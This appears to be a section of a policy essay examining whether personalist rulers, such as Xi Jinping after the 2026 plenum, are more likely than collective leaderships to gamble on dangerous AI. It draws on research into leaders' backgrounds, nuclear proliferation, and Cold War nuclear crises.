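Vote trading can also lead a politburo to approve AI projects that leave its factions worse off overall. Suppose a politburo contains a security faction, an army faction and an industrial faction, each with its own risky AI project. To use invented numbers, each project is worth 5 to its sponsor, but its risks count as a loss of 2 for every faction, including the sponsor. If the politburo votes on each project separately, each loses two to one. If the army and security factions trade votes, both of their projects pass. Those two factions each gain 5 and lose 4, while the industrial faction loses 4, so the three together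 are worse off by 2. A personalist ruler who bore the combined gains and losses of all three factions would reject both projects, because each brings a gain of 5 and a total loss of 6.

Collective leadership therefore protects well against a gamble that only the leader wants. It protects much less well when several powerful agencies each want their own AI system, especially if the public bears most of the harm.

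### China after the October 2026 plenum

China's Central Committee met from October 26 to 29, 2026. Of the 376 full and alternate members named in 2022, 279 attended. That was the highest rate of absence since Mao, according to The Straits Times' *China's Communist Party conclave on toughening discipline sees record expulsions, absences*. The meeting confirmed the expulsion of a record 33 officials from the party, including two former Politburo members. One of them, General Zhang Youxia, had ranked second to Xi in the military command.

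The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, had seven members in 2022. Only Xi and Zhang Shengmin remain, and Zhang made his career enforcing discipline rather than commanding troops. The Tribune (2026) reports that only two of the 44 uniformed officers elected as full members of the Central Committee in 2022 still have their seats. It also quotes Neil Thomas of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who cautions that an unexplained absence isn't definitive proof of a purge.

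One interpretation is that Xi dominates the party completely. He has removed generals and Politburo members, including former allies, and nobody has visibly resisted. China Leadership Monitor lists four norms that Deng left behind, none of which fully survives: a regular political calendar, retirement, orderly succession, and a tacit agreement not to pursue the highest officials for corruption. In Boix and Svolik's terms, potential rebels would need many more allies than before, and the officers best placed to organize a rebellion are gone.

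Another interpretation is that Xi is increasingly isolated. He approved the 2022 military leadership himself and then removed most of it, so either he misjudged these men for years or he no longer trusts people he once judged well. Brookings' *Why is Xi Jinping purging leaders of his own party?* (2026) describes fear among officials at every level. The plenum confirmed the expulsion of 24 full members but promoted only ten alternates to replace them, and Thomas wonders whether too many of the other alternates had political problems. Ruby Osman of the Tony Blair Institute thinks Xi accepts disruption now to build a disciplined party that will pursue his priorities under later leaders, and she is less inclined to see him as fighting rivals.

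Dominance and isolation probably go together. Torigian told Kuo that Xi has the same tools as Deng, including compromising material and control of the army and police, but lacks Deng's prestige as a founder of the revolution. A leader in that position may rely more on fear, which removes both rivals and candid advisers. The purges are strong evidence that Xi's colleagues can't restrain him but weaker evidence that he is in danger, because outsiders would see much the same purges whether the plots against him were real or imagined.

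If Xi wanted to gamble on AI, it is hard to identify anyone in the leadership who could refuse. His power to impose caution is less certain. In January 2026 he complained that some officials "comply outwardly while defying inwardly," and the number of officials disciplined for box-ticking and shifting responsibility to others rose from 46,000 in 2023 to 118,000 in 2025. Officials who fill in forms just to satisfy anti-corruption inspectors could treat AI safety tests the same way.

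## The leader's own background and psychology

A leader's character should have more influence on what his government does if nobody in it can refuse him. This is hard to test because a country's circumstances affect both who leads it and what he does. Researchers can get around this problem by studying leaders who died unexpectedly in office, since neither voters nor generals chose when those countries changed leaders.

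### When a leader dies in office

In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) studied 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. They left out assassinations, which may happen because a country is in trouble. They compared economic growth in the five years before and after each death, and tested whether the change was larger than that country's usual fluctuations.

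Jones and Olken estimate that, on average, a leader who is better by one standard deviation adds about 1.5 percentage points to yearly economic growth. The figure is 2.1 points for autocrats, but they found no detectable effect for democratic leaders. Among autocrats, they found strong effects in countries without political parties and none in countries with them. That comparison is close to the one between personalist and institutionalized rule, but the study covers only 57 leader deaths, so each group is small.

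The average change in growth after these deaths was almost exactly zero, because some countries grew much faster under the next leader and others much more slowly. China's growth averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent afterward. The study therefore shows that outcomes vary more under unchecked leaders, not that they are worse on average.

The steadiness of democracies may come from courts and legislators limiting what any president can do, or from each president resembling the last so closely that replacing one changes little. Jones and Olken's method can't distinguish between these explanations.

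They also looked for changes in wars after leaders' deaths and found nothing unusual, but wars are so rare that the test could easily have missed an effect. Even for growth, judging individual leaders is much harder than showing that leaders matter in general. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically distinguishable from zero.

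### Soldiers who never saw combat

A leader's past might help to predict what he will do with his freedom. In *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis used the life histories of more than 2,500 leaders who held office between 1875 and 2004 to score each leader's willingness to take risks. *Introducing the LEAD Dataset* (Stam, Ellis and Horowitz, 2015) describes the data behind the scores, which cover military service, childhood, education, family and earlier jobs.

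Taking part in a rebellion and serving in the military without seeing combat both stood out as predictors of a leader's use of force. Ellis, Stam and Horowitz (2016), in *What Motivates Leaders To Go To War?*, explain that leaders who served without seeing combat know the military and are comfortable using it, but have never faced death in battle. Kaiser Wilhelm II is their example. A former rebel who governs has already taken a dangerous risk, and has probably learned that such risks succeed.

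In an early version of their research, *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*, Horowitz and Stam (2012) report that the typical leader had about a 12 percent chance of starting a militarized dispute in a given year. The chance was about 17 percent for former rebels, 18 percent for leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat, and 24 percent for former rebels who had also served without seeing combat. Combat veterans were near the average, at 13 percent.

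The effects also depended on the regime. In the most autocratic countries, military service without combat raised the chance of a dispute by about 15 percentage points, and combat experience raised it by about 8. In other countries, service without combat made almost no difference and combat experience had no effect. This fits the idea that a leader's character matters more when fewer people can stop him. The results for former rebels fit less well, since a rebel past mattered about as much in other countries as in the most autocratic ones. Horowitz and Stam also used a general score for autocracy, which doesn't distinguish rule by a politburo from rule by a strongman.

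Countries that expect a war may choose soldiers to lead them, which would produce some of the same pattern. Horowitz and Stam controlled for whether another state had challenged the country in the previous five years, but such a control can't capture everything a country's elite expected. Some of their groups are also tiny. Only 15 leaders of military regimes had served without seeing combat, which is too few to support reliable conclusions about them.

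The risk score is harder to interpret than the record of disputes. In Virginia Magazine's *Fight or Flight*, Stam says he was surprised that democracies didn't screen out risk-takers. John F. Kennedy scored high, and Ronald Reagan was among the ten highest since 1870. Stam counts Reagan's offer of nuclear disarmament to Mikhail Gorbachev as a large risk, along with José Figueres's abolition of Costa Rica's army. If starting a war and abolishing an army both confirm a high score, almost any bold decision will seem to confirm it. But Stam is probably right that an appetite for risk can lead toward peace as well as war. A ruler with that appetite might rush an untested AI system into service, or he might stop his own program in the hope that a rival would do the same.

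These patterns describe groups and are a poor guide to individuals. Jimmy Carter served on submarines without seeing combat, and Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that he was far from the most aggressive American president. Xi Jinping also served without seeing combat, as a uniformed secretary to a senior defense official from 1979 to 1982. China has not fought a war since he took power.

### Former rebels and nuclear weapons

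Nuclear programs resemble AI more closely than border disputes do, because a ruler has to commit money and accept danger for years before he gains anything. *When Leaders Matter* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz 2013) examined 1,322 leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000, of whom 41, in 16 countries, pursued nuclear weapons. It counted a leader as a former rebel if he had joined an effort to overthrow a government before taking office. This definition covers Mao and Saddam Hussein, but also Charles de Gaulle, who fought the German occupation of France, and Jawaharlal Nehru, who opposed British rule in India without violence.

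In the 1980s, former rebels pursued nuclear weapons in 8.4 percent of their years in office, compared with 2.2 percent for other leaders. After adjusting for neighbors, alliances, wealth, civil war and other factors, Fuhrmann and Horowitz estimated that former rebels were 6.4 times as likely to pursue nuclear weapons. *Rebel With A Bomb* (2015), a summary of the published version of their study, gives the figure as five times.

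The ratio of 6.4 is more trustworthy than the probabilities behind it, which are nearly 25 percent and about 4 percent a year. Those probabilities apply to a ruler who has just taken office, when a new program is most likely. The same model gives West Germany under Helmut Schmidt in 1974 a 28 percent chance of pursuing the bomb, or 76 percent with a former rebel in his place. Schmidt never pursued it, and both numbers seem high for a country under American protection.

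Former rebels often become personalist rulers, so Fuhrmann and Horowitz added personalist rule to their model to check whether it explained the whole difference. The odds for former rebels fell only from about eight times those of other leaders to about seven. (Odds ratios are larger than the ratios of probabilities given above.) Personalist rule itself nearly tripled the odds, though that estimate is much less certain. A ruler's past and his freedom from restraint therefore seem to matter separately.

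A third of the 41 leaders came from France and Yugoslavia, where many politicians of the wartime generation had resisted the Germans and successive governments continued the same program. The results hold when these two countries are excluded. On Fuhrmann and Horowitz's list, 15 of the 27 leaders who sought the bomb in the other 14 countries were former rebels, while former rebels account for about 36 percent of all the years in office in the study. Even this cruder comparison shows a difference, but it includes very few people.

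Fuhrmann and Horowitz offer two reasons why leaders who were once rebels want nuclear weapons, but can't tell which matters more. These leaders may value national independence so highly that they distrust any ally's promise of protection, or they may worry less about danger. With AI, a ruler who cared most about independence would want a system that no foreign company or government could switch off but could still test it carefully, while one who worried less about danger would be more willing to skip the tests.

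A nuclear program reflects the decisions of many people besides the leader. *The Study of Leaders in Nuclear Proliferation and How to Reinvigorate It* therefore suggests that researchers should try to explain the leader's own attitude toward the weapons instead of the state's actions. The same approach would help in studying AI, since a state may race to develop it because its companies want to, whatever its ruler thinks.

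### Pride, fear and narcissism

For *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), Jacques Hymans analyzed leaders' speeches to see how they viewed their nation in relation to others. The leaders most likely to want the bomb, whom he calls oppositional nationalists, see a foreign rival as a fundamental enemy and their own nation as at least its equal. Fear makes them want the bomb for protection, and pride convinces them that their country can build it. Hymans thinks such leaders are rare, which would explain why so few of the countries able to build nuclear weapons have done so.

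His evidence comes from France, India, Australia and Argentina, and four countries are too few to show how often the pattern holds. Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggest that fighting in a rebellion may be one way leaders acquire this outlook. A leader with the same mixture of fear and pride would highly value an AI lead and might underestimate how hard it is to control the AI his engineers build.

Other scholars look for a personality disorder. Jerrold Post, a psychiatrist who founded the CIA's unit for profiling foreign leaders, analyzed Saddam Hussein for Congress in December 1990. He described malignant narcissism, which combines grandiosity, suspicion, readiness to use violence and lack of conscience. Betty Glad, in *Why Tyrants Go Too Far* (2002), used the same idea to explain why Hitler, Stalin and Saddam overreached. In her account, these traits help a man win power in a brutal system. Once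 nobody can check him, he acts on his fantasies, makes enemies and becomes more suspicious, which drives him to further excess.

Such profiles are less reliable because psychiatrists seldom examine the people they describe. During Barry Goldwater's 1964 presidential campaign, 1,189 American psychiatrists told a magazine that he was psychologically unfit for the office. He sued the magazine for libel and won. Since 1973, the American Psychiatric Association has considered it unethical for its members to give a professional opinion on a public figure they have not examined.

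Dictators are especially hard to diagnose. A ruler who suspects his generals may be mentally ill, or he may have good reason, given how many coups succeed. His boasting may be propaganda, and twenty years of flattery could make an ordinary man grandiose. Psychological profiles can also be too flexible to test. Post expected Saddam to retreat from Kuwait if he could keep power and to fight if he felt cornered, which fits either outcome. Glad's account is most useful for its claim that unchecked power makes such traits worse, but that claim is as much about missing institutions as about the ruler's psychology.

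### Leaders whom nobody vetted

Gautam Mukunda's *Indispensable* (2012) connects a leader's character to the way he reached office. Some systems watch candidates for years, through a series of posts, and reject those who seem unsuitable, a process Mukunda calls filtration. Leaders who pass through it tend to be competent and much alike, so replacing one with another makes little difference. Leaders who skip it, through a sudden crisis, an inheritance or an unusual election, are more often brilliant or disastrous.

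Repeated rounds of promotion can quickly filter out reckless politicians. Suppose 10 of 100 ambitious politicians are reckless, and each round removes half of the reckless ones and none of the others. After four rounds, fewer than one in a hundred of those remaining is reckless, while a leader who skipped all four still has a one in ten chance of being reckless. Real promotion rounds would also remove gifted people whose ideas seem strange to their superiors.

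Mukunda compared historians' rankings of American presidents and found that those with little experience of high office, whom he calls unfiltered, were mostly near the top or the bottom, while experienced ones were nearer the middle. The comparison is suggestive, but crises might explain the pattern, because countries may turn to outsiders when they are in trouble, and historians give the highest and lowest marks to presidents who faced great crises. Abraham Lincoln, Mukunda's leading example of an unfiltered success, would probably rank lower if he had governed in a quiet decade.

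Filtration also explains why elections alone might not screen out risk-takers, although Stam expected they would. Voters can choose somebody whom no party elder or colleague has watched in office. Donald Trump had held no public office before he became president in 2017. Kim Jong Un also skipped the filter, because he inherited power in his twenties. Xi spent about three decades in local, provincial and national posts, and the officials who promoted him either didn't foresee that he would override the rules of collective leadership or accepted that he would. A filter works only on the traits a candidate shows while others can still reject him, and it can't prevent changes that come with power.

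The violent climb to power that Weeks describes itself selects for leaders who are, on average, more willing to take risks. Hereditary rule should produce a wide mix of characters without that tilt toward risk.

### Why the spread matters

Research on growth and on filtration suggests that personalist rule widens the range of outcomes, and research on conflict suggests that it also moves the average toward risk. The table uses invented numbers to show how much each change could matter if a single reckless ruler were enough to cause a disaster. It assumes that rulers' appetites for risk follow a bell curve, that anyone who scores above 80 would take the AI gamble, and that checked rulers average 50, with a standard deviation of 10.

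| Rulers | Chance that one ruler is reckless | At least one of three | At least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average 50, spread 10 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Average 60, spread 10 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 21% |
| Average 50, spread 20 | 6.7% | 19% | 50% |
| Average 60, spread 20 | 16% | 40% | 82% |

The typical ruler is no more reckless in the third row than in the first, but the chance that at least one of ten would take the gamble rises from about 1 percent to 50 percent. The wider spread also produces more very cautious rulers, with 6.7 percent scoring below 20. But if one reckless ruler's AI system can harm every country, cautious rulers can't offset that risk the way a good dictator's economic growth can offset a bad one's in an average.

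The spread matters so much in this example because only an extreme ruler takes the gamble. If everyone who scored above 60 would take it, raising the average by 10 would make half of all rulers reckless, while doubling the spread would make only 31 percent reckless. Which change is more dangerous depends on how tempting the gamble looks. The spread would matter more for an AI system that most experts considered likely to escape control, since it would tempt only unusual rulers, but the average would matter more if the system looked fairly safe and promised an advantage large enough to tempt ordinary ones.

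The calculation also assumes that each ruler chooses independently. If one ruler races and the others follow because they fear falling behind, the most reckless ruler can determine how fast they all move.

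## Why personalist rulers seek nuclear weapons

Nuclear programs are among the closest precedents for a choice about advanced AI. In *Making It Personal*, Way and Weeks (2014) found that personalist dictatorships were substantially more likely than other regimes to pursue nuclear weapons. For years, scholars had thought that the type of government made little difference. Way and Weeks attribute that conclusion to earlier studies comparing democracies with all other regimes, which grouped Muammar Gaddafi with the officers who ran Brazil.

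### Power without generals

Any government might want nuclear weapons to deter an enemy, gain prestige or please its scientists and officers. Way and Weeks add another motive, protecting the regime rather than the country, which should be strongest under personalist rule. Personalist rulers make foreign enemies by attacking neighbors and abusing their own people, and an enemy that doesn't want to conquer the country may still want to remove its ruler. A small arsenal would discourage an invasion. It would also discourage covert plots, because the weapons could fall into the hands of a rogue army faction or terrorists if the regime collapsed.

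A strong conventional army would also protect a personalist ruler from foreign enemies, but it could overthrow him. Saddam Hussein feared a coup so much that he limited communication even between senior officers, which left them barely able to plan or train together. A nuclear program relies on scientists, who rarely stage coups, so it lets a ruler gain strength against foreign enemies without undoing his coup-proofing, the arrangements that keep his own forces from overthrowing him. This reasoning is strongest while the weapon is still being developed, since a finished arsenal needs crews and guards who could turn against him.

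A personalist ruler also has few colleagues who can refuse him money for a nuclear program. North Korea kept funding its program through the famine of the 1990s. By one estimate that Way and Weeks cite, it later spent $700 million a year on nuclear weapons. That was nearly 2 percent of its national income, about the share that the average country spent on its entire military.

Sanctions should also trouble a personalist ruler less, because he can keep his own household supplied and blame foreigners for everyone else's hardship. But Way and Weeks acknowledge that Escribà-Folch and Wright found in 2010 that sanctions destabilize personalist dictators more than party or military rulers, possibly because personalists depend on foreign income to pay their supporters. If sanctions do threaten personalists more, pursuing nuclear weapons is riskier for them than the theory assumes.

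Giving up a nuclear program can look even more dangerous to a ruler. Saddam and Gaddafi both ended theirs, and both were later overthrown and killed. The Wilson Center's *Nuclear Weapons in International Politics* suggests that authoritarian leaders may now have a personal interest in keeping their nuclear ambitions. For a ruler who agrees, the gain *G* in the earlier inequality includes his own survival.

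### Who pursued the bomb

The detailed figures come from Way and Weeks (2012), *Making it Personal*, a January 2012 draft of the article. It follows each country year by year from 1946 to 2009 and drops a country once it has the bomb. Because scholars disagree about when some programs began and whether others were serious, Way and Weeks ran every analysis on two sets of dates, Singh and Way's and Jo and Gartzke's.

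| Personalist regimes and the pursuit of nuclear weapons (2012 draft) | Singh and Way's dates | Jo and Gartzke's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of personalist years spent in pursuit | 7% | 5.4% |
| Share of other regimes' years spent in pursuit | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds of pursuit relative to other regimes, basic model | 11 | 25 |
| Same, plausible proliferators only | 5 | 6 |
| Rate of starting a program relative to other regimes, basic model | 2.5 | 2.4 |
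| Same, plausible proliferators only | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Number of program starts | 17 | 15 |

The basic model adjusts for a country's land borders and for how long it has gone without pursuing the bomb. The models of plausible proliferators add military capabilities and income, and exclude countries with economies smaller than that of any country that ever started a program, such as Vanuatu. In these models, the odds fall from 11 to 5 and from 25 to 6. Way and Weeks attribute almost all of this drop to missing economic data, which removes most of the years after 2000, when personalist Libya and North Korea still had programs. A few long-running programs evidently have a large effect on the size of the estimate. Still, the result held when Way and Weeks removed North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya one at a time.

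Way and Weeks deliberately left out controls that earlier studies had used, such as alliances and past conflicts. Personalist rulers start more disputes, which give a country more reason to want the bomb. Controlling for disputes would therefore remove part of the effect of personalist rule, as controlling for revolutions can in studies of conflict. Way and Weeks controlled for land borders instead, because neighbors can make a country less safe and a ruler seldom changes how many a country has.

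Leaving out controls can also bias the estimates, because a threatening neighborhood might produce both personalist rulers and nuclear programs, as Kim argued about juntas and border disputes. A count of borders is a crude measure of threat, but when Way and Weeks replaced it with measures of rivalry or actual disputes, their estimates rose slightly. The result therefore doesn't seem to come from their choice of controls.

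A more serious problem is that counting years of pursuit gives more weight to slow or failed programs. A government that builds a bomb in five years adds five years to the data, while Libya, which never built one, adds 34 on Singh and Way's list. (It adds none on Jo and Gartzke's, which doesn't count Libya as having a program.) Personalist regimes could therefore rank highest in the table simply because their programs take longer.

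To rule this out, Way and Weeks also estimated how likely each country was to start a program in a given year if it had not yet done so. In the basic model, personalist regimes started programs at about 2.5 times the rate of other regimes, a far smaller ratio than the one for years of pursuit. The estimate is also imprecise, as the draft's standard error implies a 95 percent range from about 0.9 (a slightly lower rate than other regimes) to 6.7.

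The estimate is fragile because it rests on so few starts, as an invented example shows. Suppose personalist regimes account for a fifth of all country-years and for 6 of 17 starts. Their rate of starts is then 2.2 times that of other regimes. If a historian reclassifies two of the six rulers as non-personalist, the ratio falls to 1.2. Real cases, such as Iran, are open to this kind of dispute. Jo and Gartzke date Iran's program to 1974, under the Shah, while Singh and Way date its pursuit of a weapon to 1985, under Ayatollah Khomeini. Way and Weeks don't count Khomeini as a personalist ruler, though they note that many scholars would.

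Fuhrmann and Horowitz controlled for whether the leader was a former rebel and estimated a ratio of close to three, but their estimate covers many of the same programs, so it adds limited support. Personalist rulers probably start more nuclear programs than others, though two or three times as many is easier to defend than five or six.

### Why many of these programs fail

Some states that try to build nuclear weapons fail. *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans 2012) counts seven countries that began dedicated weapons projects before 1970, all of which succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, three had succeeded by 2012, after an average of 17 years. Six had failed, and the outcome of Iran's program was still undecided.

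Nuclear weapons projects slowed down, even though the spread of nuclear knowledge should have sped them up. Export controls don't explain the slowdown because, as Hymans points out, they were weak until the 1990s, long after it began. A lack of money doesn't explain it either, since the countries that failed had, on average, higher incomes per person at the start than those that succeeded.

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans blames the failures of bomb projects on how rulers treat their scientists. These projects need thousands of skilled people to cooperate, admit mistakes and choose methods on technical grounds. Some states have civil services strong enough to keep politicians out of those choices. In the states Hymans calls neopatrimonial, a "big man" rules without a civil service that can do this. Officials expect him to interfere, and he interferes more the more he wants the bomb.

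Iraq is his main example. Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over the nuclear program in 1987. According to the Carnegie Endowment, he abruptly switched it from one method of enriching uranium to another. He asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the centrifuge team, how long the first machine would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, so he said one. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and the costly rotor cracked on its first test run. After spending ten years and a billion dollars, Iraq had produced no weapons-grade uranium.

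Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reconstructed the Iraqi and Libyan nuclear programs from documents and interviews for her book *Unclear Physics*, and found that both had too little supervision. In Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016), she describes Libyan laboratories that stood empty because staff disliked the commute or had taken second jobs. Iraq's program leaders hid major failures and delays from Saddam. He realized they weren't telling him everything, but nobody in his government was capable of auditing them. Both rulers had weakened their states to secure their power, Saddam by fragmenting the bureaucracy and Gaddafi by dismantling it. Neither had a realistic idea of how long a bomb would take.

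Gaurav Kampani makes a related objection in McAllister, Chase and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (2013), a set of reviews of Hymans's book. Saddam left his scientists largely alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they made little progress. Kampani blames their director's authoritarian management, along with shortages of skilled people and industry. He also asks why the same regime succeeded with missiles and chemical weapons. Those technologies were easier, so Saddam's management may still be partly to blame for the nuclear program's failure, but the contrast suggests that the difficulty of the task mattered too.

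The two accounts of Iraq are more compatible than the dispute implies. A ruler who can't check what his scientists report may leave them alone for years, discover that they are far behind, and then send someone to bully them. The historians disagree more sharply about the result. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq was dangerously close to a breakthrough when the 1991 war interrupted it, while Hymans thinks the program had already collapsed from within.

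A ruler without trustworthy experts can also fall for a fraud. Juan Perón of Argentina put an Austrian physicist, Ronald Richter, in charge of his early nuclear program and in 1951 announced that Richter had achieved controlled fusion. Perón learned that the claim was false from the ridicule it drew abroad.

Nuclear programs can still succeed under one-man rule. Way and Weeks count Stalin as a personalist, yet the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after it began pursuing one in earnest. The Soviet state had a large, capable bureaucracy, and its physicists kept much of their autonomy even inside a police state. China's program succeeded in nine years under General Nie Rongzhen, who favored technical skill over political reliability. North Korea also succeeded, after a quarter of a century.

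Personalist regimes start nuclear weapons programs more often than other regimes but are less likely to finish them, which partly offsets the difference. If they start programs 2.5 times as often and their success rate is half that of other regimes (a number chosen only for illustration), they acquire the bomb 1.25 times as often. Personalist rulers can therefore be much more likely than others to seek a dangerous technology but only somewhat more likely to add to the danger by acquiring it, at least when the technology is as hard to build as a bomb.

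### Dangerous before the bomb is finished

A nuclear program can affect a ruler's behavior before it produces a weapon. Scholars call a country "latent" if it has the technology to make a bomb fairly soon but hasn't made one. *When personalism matters* (2024) counts a country as latent if it has facilities to enrich uranium or extract plutonium, even on a laboratory scale. It examines disputes between pairs of states from 1945 to 2000 and finds that personalist regimes were nearly twice as likely as others to be latent, and that latent states with personalist rulers started more conflicts than other latent states.

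The proposed reason is that a ruler with nuclear latency, the ability to build a bomb soon, expects enemies to hesitate before retaliating, and that nobody around him dares to question this. The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect of latency was statistically detectable only for rulers who scored above about two-thirds on the personalism index, and only by a lenient standard. A ruler may also build enrichment plants because he already plans to fight, in which case latency would be a sign of his intentions rather than their cause.

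It is hard to tell whether the prospect of a nuclear weapon influenced Saddam's decision to invade Kuwait in August 1990. Confidence in a future bomb may have encouraged him. But Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, concludes that Saddam invaded without waiting for the bomb because he had basically given up on his scientists.

A promising but unfinished AI system would create the same uncertainty. If a ruler thought rivals already feared his system, he might take risks abroad before his engineers knew whether it worked.

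### How AI projects differ

A nuclear program begins when a government orders one, but private companies began most of the leading AI programs without such an order. We can therefore learn little about countries that already have AI programs from how often personalist rulers start nuclear ones. A personalist ruler in one of these countries must decide whether to restrain the companies, hurry them or take them over. Because investors provide much of the money, having no colleagues who might refuse him a budget matters less than having no one who might enforce a safety rule.

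Private development also weakens the protection that incompetence has provided so far. A company's engineers can have the autonomy that Hymans considers essential, at least until somebody like Kamel takes charge, and by then the system may be nearly finished. Kamel's deadline led to a broken rotor, which was useless but harmless to other countries. Engineers who skip an AI system's safety tests to meet a deadline may still deliver a system that works well enough to deploy but has undiscovered faults.

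A determined country can eventually enrich its own uranium, but very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and most of that production is in Taiwan. A ruler like Gaddafi could not train a leading system without foreign suppliers, whatever he was willing to spend. He might still obtain a finished one, because a trained model is a set of files that people can copy, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it. A copied model would also need much less assembly than the imported equipment at Libya's nuclear sites, much of which was still in its packing crates when inspectors arrived after 2003.

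Nuclear weapons and AI differ most after the project succeeds. A bomb can protect a ruler for decades without exploding, whereas an AI system provides most of its benefits only while it is running, and each new use is another chance for something to go wrong. The rulers in Way and Weeks's data risked money, sanctions and airstrikes, but building a bomb carried little chance of an accident that would kill them. Their record is good evidence that personalist rulers will give up a lot to protect themselves and that few people can stop them, but much weaker evidence that they would accept a serious chance of losing control of what they had built. Way and Weeks's argument about scientists may also fail for AI, because a ruler can trust a laboratory with a bomb that does nothing by itself, but an advanced AI system might act without orders from him or the scientists.

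## Nuclear decisions under Mao, Khrushchev and the Kims

Historians have to study how individual rulers acted in crises, because counts of nuclear programs don't show how rulers behaved once nuclear war was possible. Mao Zedong and the three Kims of North Korea dominated their governments. Nikita Khrushchev did not, and Way and Weeks don't count him as a personalist, yet he took the largest single gamble of the five. Soviet minutes record many of Khrushchev's decisions, and speeches and memoirs cover Mao's. For North Korea, outsiders have little more than laws and official speeches.

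### Mao's talk and Mao's arsenal

In November 1957 Mao told a meeting of the world's communist parties in Moscow that a nuclear war might kill a third or even half of the world's 2.7 billion people, but that the survivors would live under socialism and the population would eventually recover (*Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech*, 1957). Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that the Czechoslovak leader, Antonín Novotný, complained afterward that his country had only twelve million people.

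China had no nuclear weapons in 1957, and American officials had hinted at using theirs against it. Such hints work only on leaders who fear the bomb, so Mao had good reason to sound unafraid. But in *Remarks at Meeting for Representatives of Communist and Workers' Parties in Moscow* (1957), he urged his fellow socialists to take their enemies seriously, even as he called reactionaries "paper tigers". In September 1958, his artillery was shelling the Nationalist-held island of Quemoy. In *Speech, Mao Zedong at the Fifteenth Meeting of the Supreme State Council* (1958), given in Beijing that month, he said that the Americans and the Chinese both feared war, and that the question was who feared it more. The day after the speech, his premier, Zhou Enlai, offered to resume talks with Washington.

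Mao pursued the bomb despite great hardship in China. By the summer of 1961, the Soviet Union had withdrawn its help, famine was killing millions of Chinese, and some senior leaders wanted to slow the program down. According to John Lewis and Xue Litai's *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), the foreign minister, Chen Yi, wanted to continue even if the Chinese had to pawn their trousers. The program continued, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

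On the day of the test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Western estimates put its stockpile at fewer than 200 warheads when Mao died in 1976, compared with more than 20,000 American ones. M. Taylor Fravel argues in *Active Defense* (2019) that party leaders never left nuclear strategy to the generals, as they sometimes did with plans for conventional war. Mao's restraint was real, but he gave up little by it, because China was poor, its missiles were hard to build, and a first strike on either superpower with so few weapons would have been suicidal.

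Mao was less cautious about accidents. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, China launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead about 900 kilometers across its own territory to a test site in the western desert. The warhead exploded where intended, but a failure on the way could have killed many people who did not know about the test. That risk is closer to the gamble with dangerous AI than anything Mao said in Moscow.

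### The border crisis of 1969

In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and killed about thirty men. The Cultural Revolution had split China's leaders into rival groups, with Mao as the final judge between them, and historians have found no sign that any of the leaders objected to the ambush. Mao probably wanted to warn Moscow, which had invaded Czechoslovakia the year before, and he seems not to have expected the Soviet response. Chen and Wilson write in *New Evidence on Sino-Soviet Rapprochement* that the fighting brought the two countries to the brink of general war, and that Soviet leaders reportedly considered using nuclear weapons.

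Soviet officials then asked foreign governments how they would react to a nuclear strike on China. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, these inquiries convinced Chinese leaders that the threat was serious. By October they had left Beijing and put their nuclear forces on full alert, for the only time in China's history. O'Neill reports in *Nixon intervention saved China from Soviet nuclear attack* that Mao went to Wuhan and his deputy, Lin Biao, to Suzhou, while the general staff moved into a bunker in the hills outside the capital. Lin ordered 940,000 soldiers, 4,000 planes and 600 vessels to scatter from their bases.

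O'Neill credits an American warning to the Soviet ambassador with preventing an attack. That may overstate the warning's effect, because Moscow was getting the negotiations it wanted. Zhou had already met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in September, and the two sides opened border talks on October 20.

Mao suffered no consequences for a provocation that had nearly led to a nuclear war. An account from the Hoover Institution describes him tightening his command over all the armed forces afterward and weakening Lin. By several accounts, Lin's dispersal order had angered Mao because it showed that another man could mobilize the whole army. Historians still disagree about whether Lin told Mao before issuing it. Mao also began to improve relations with the United States, which gave him some protection against the enemy he had provoked.

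### Khrushchev puts missiles in Cuba

In May 1962 Khrushchev proposed secretly stationing nuclear missiles in Cuba and announcing them in November. He wanted to deter an American invasion of the island, and he had far fewer missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet soil than the Americans had aimed at the Soviet Union.

For years the main source on the decision to put missiles in Cuba was Khrushchev's memoir. Garthoff points out in *Cuban Missile Crisis* that Khrushchev told the story as he wanted people to remember it. Khrushchev said that the idea came to him in Bulgaria and that he discussed it several times with "the collective leadership", but he didn't report what anyone else thought. Sergo Mikoyan later said that his father Anastas, the first deputy prime minister, had warned Khrushchev that Fidel Castro would refuse the missiles and that the Americans would find them.

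The Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, approved the plan after two meetings in four days. *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (1962) lists thirteen men present on May 24, including Mikoyan, and records the decision to endorse Khrushchev's proposal and adopt the plan. The decision was unanimous, so Mikoyan supported a plan he had argued against. The Presidium made the plan conditional on Castro's consent, which he gave. Marshal Sergei Biryuzov, who handled the talks in Havana, reportedly said that palm trees would hide the missiles. An American spy plane photographed the sites on October 14.

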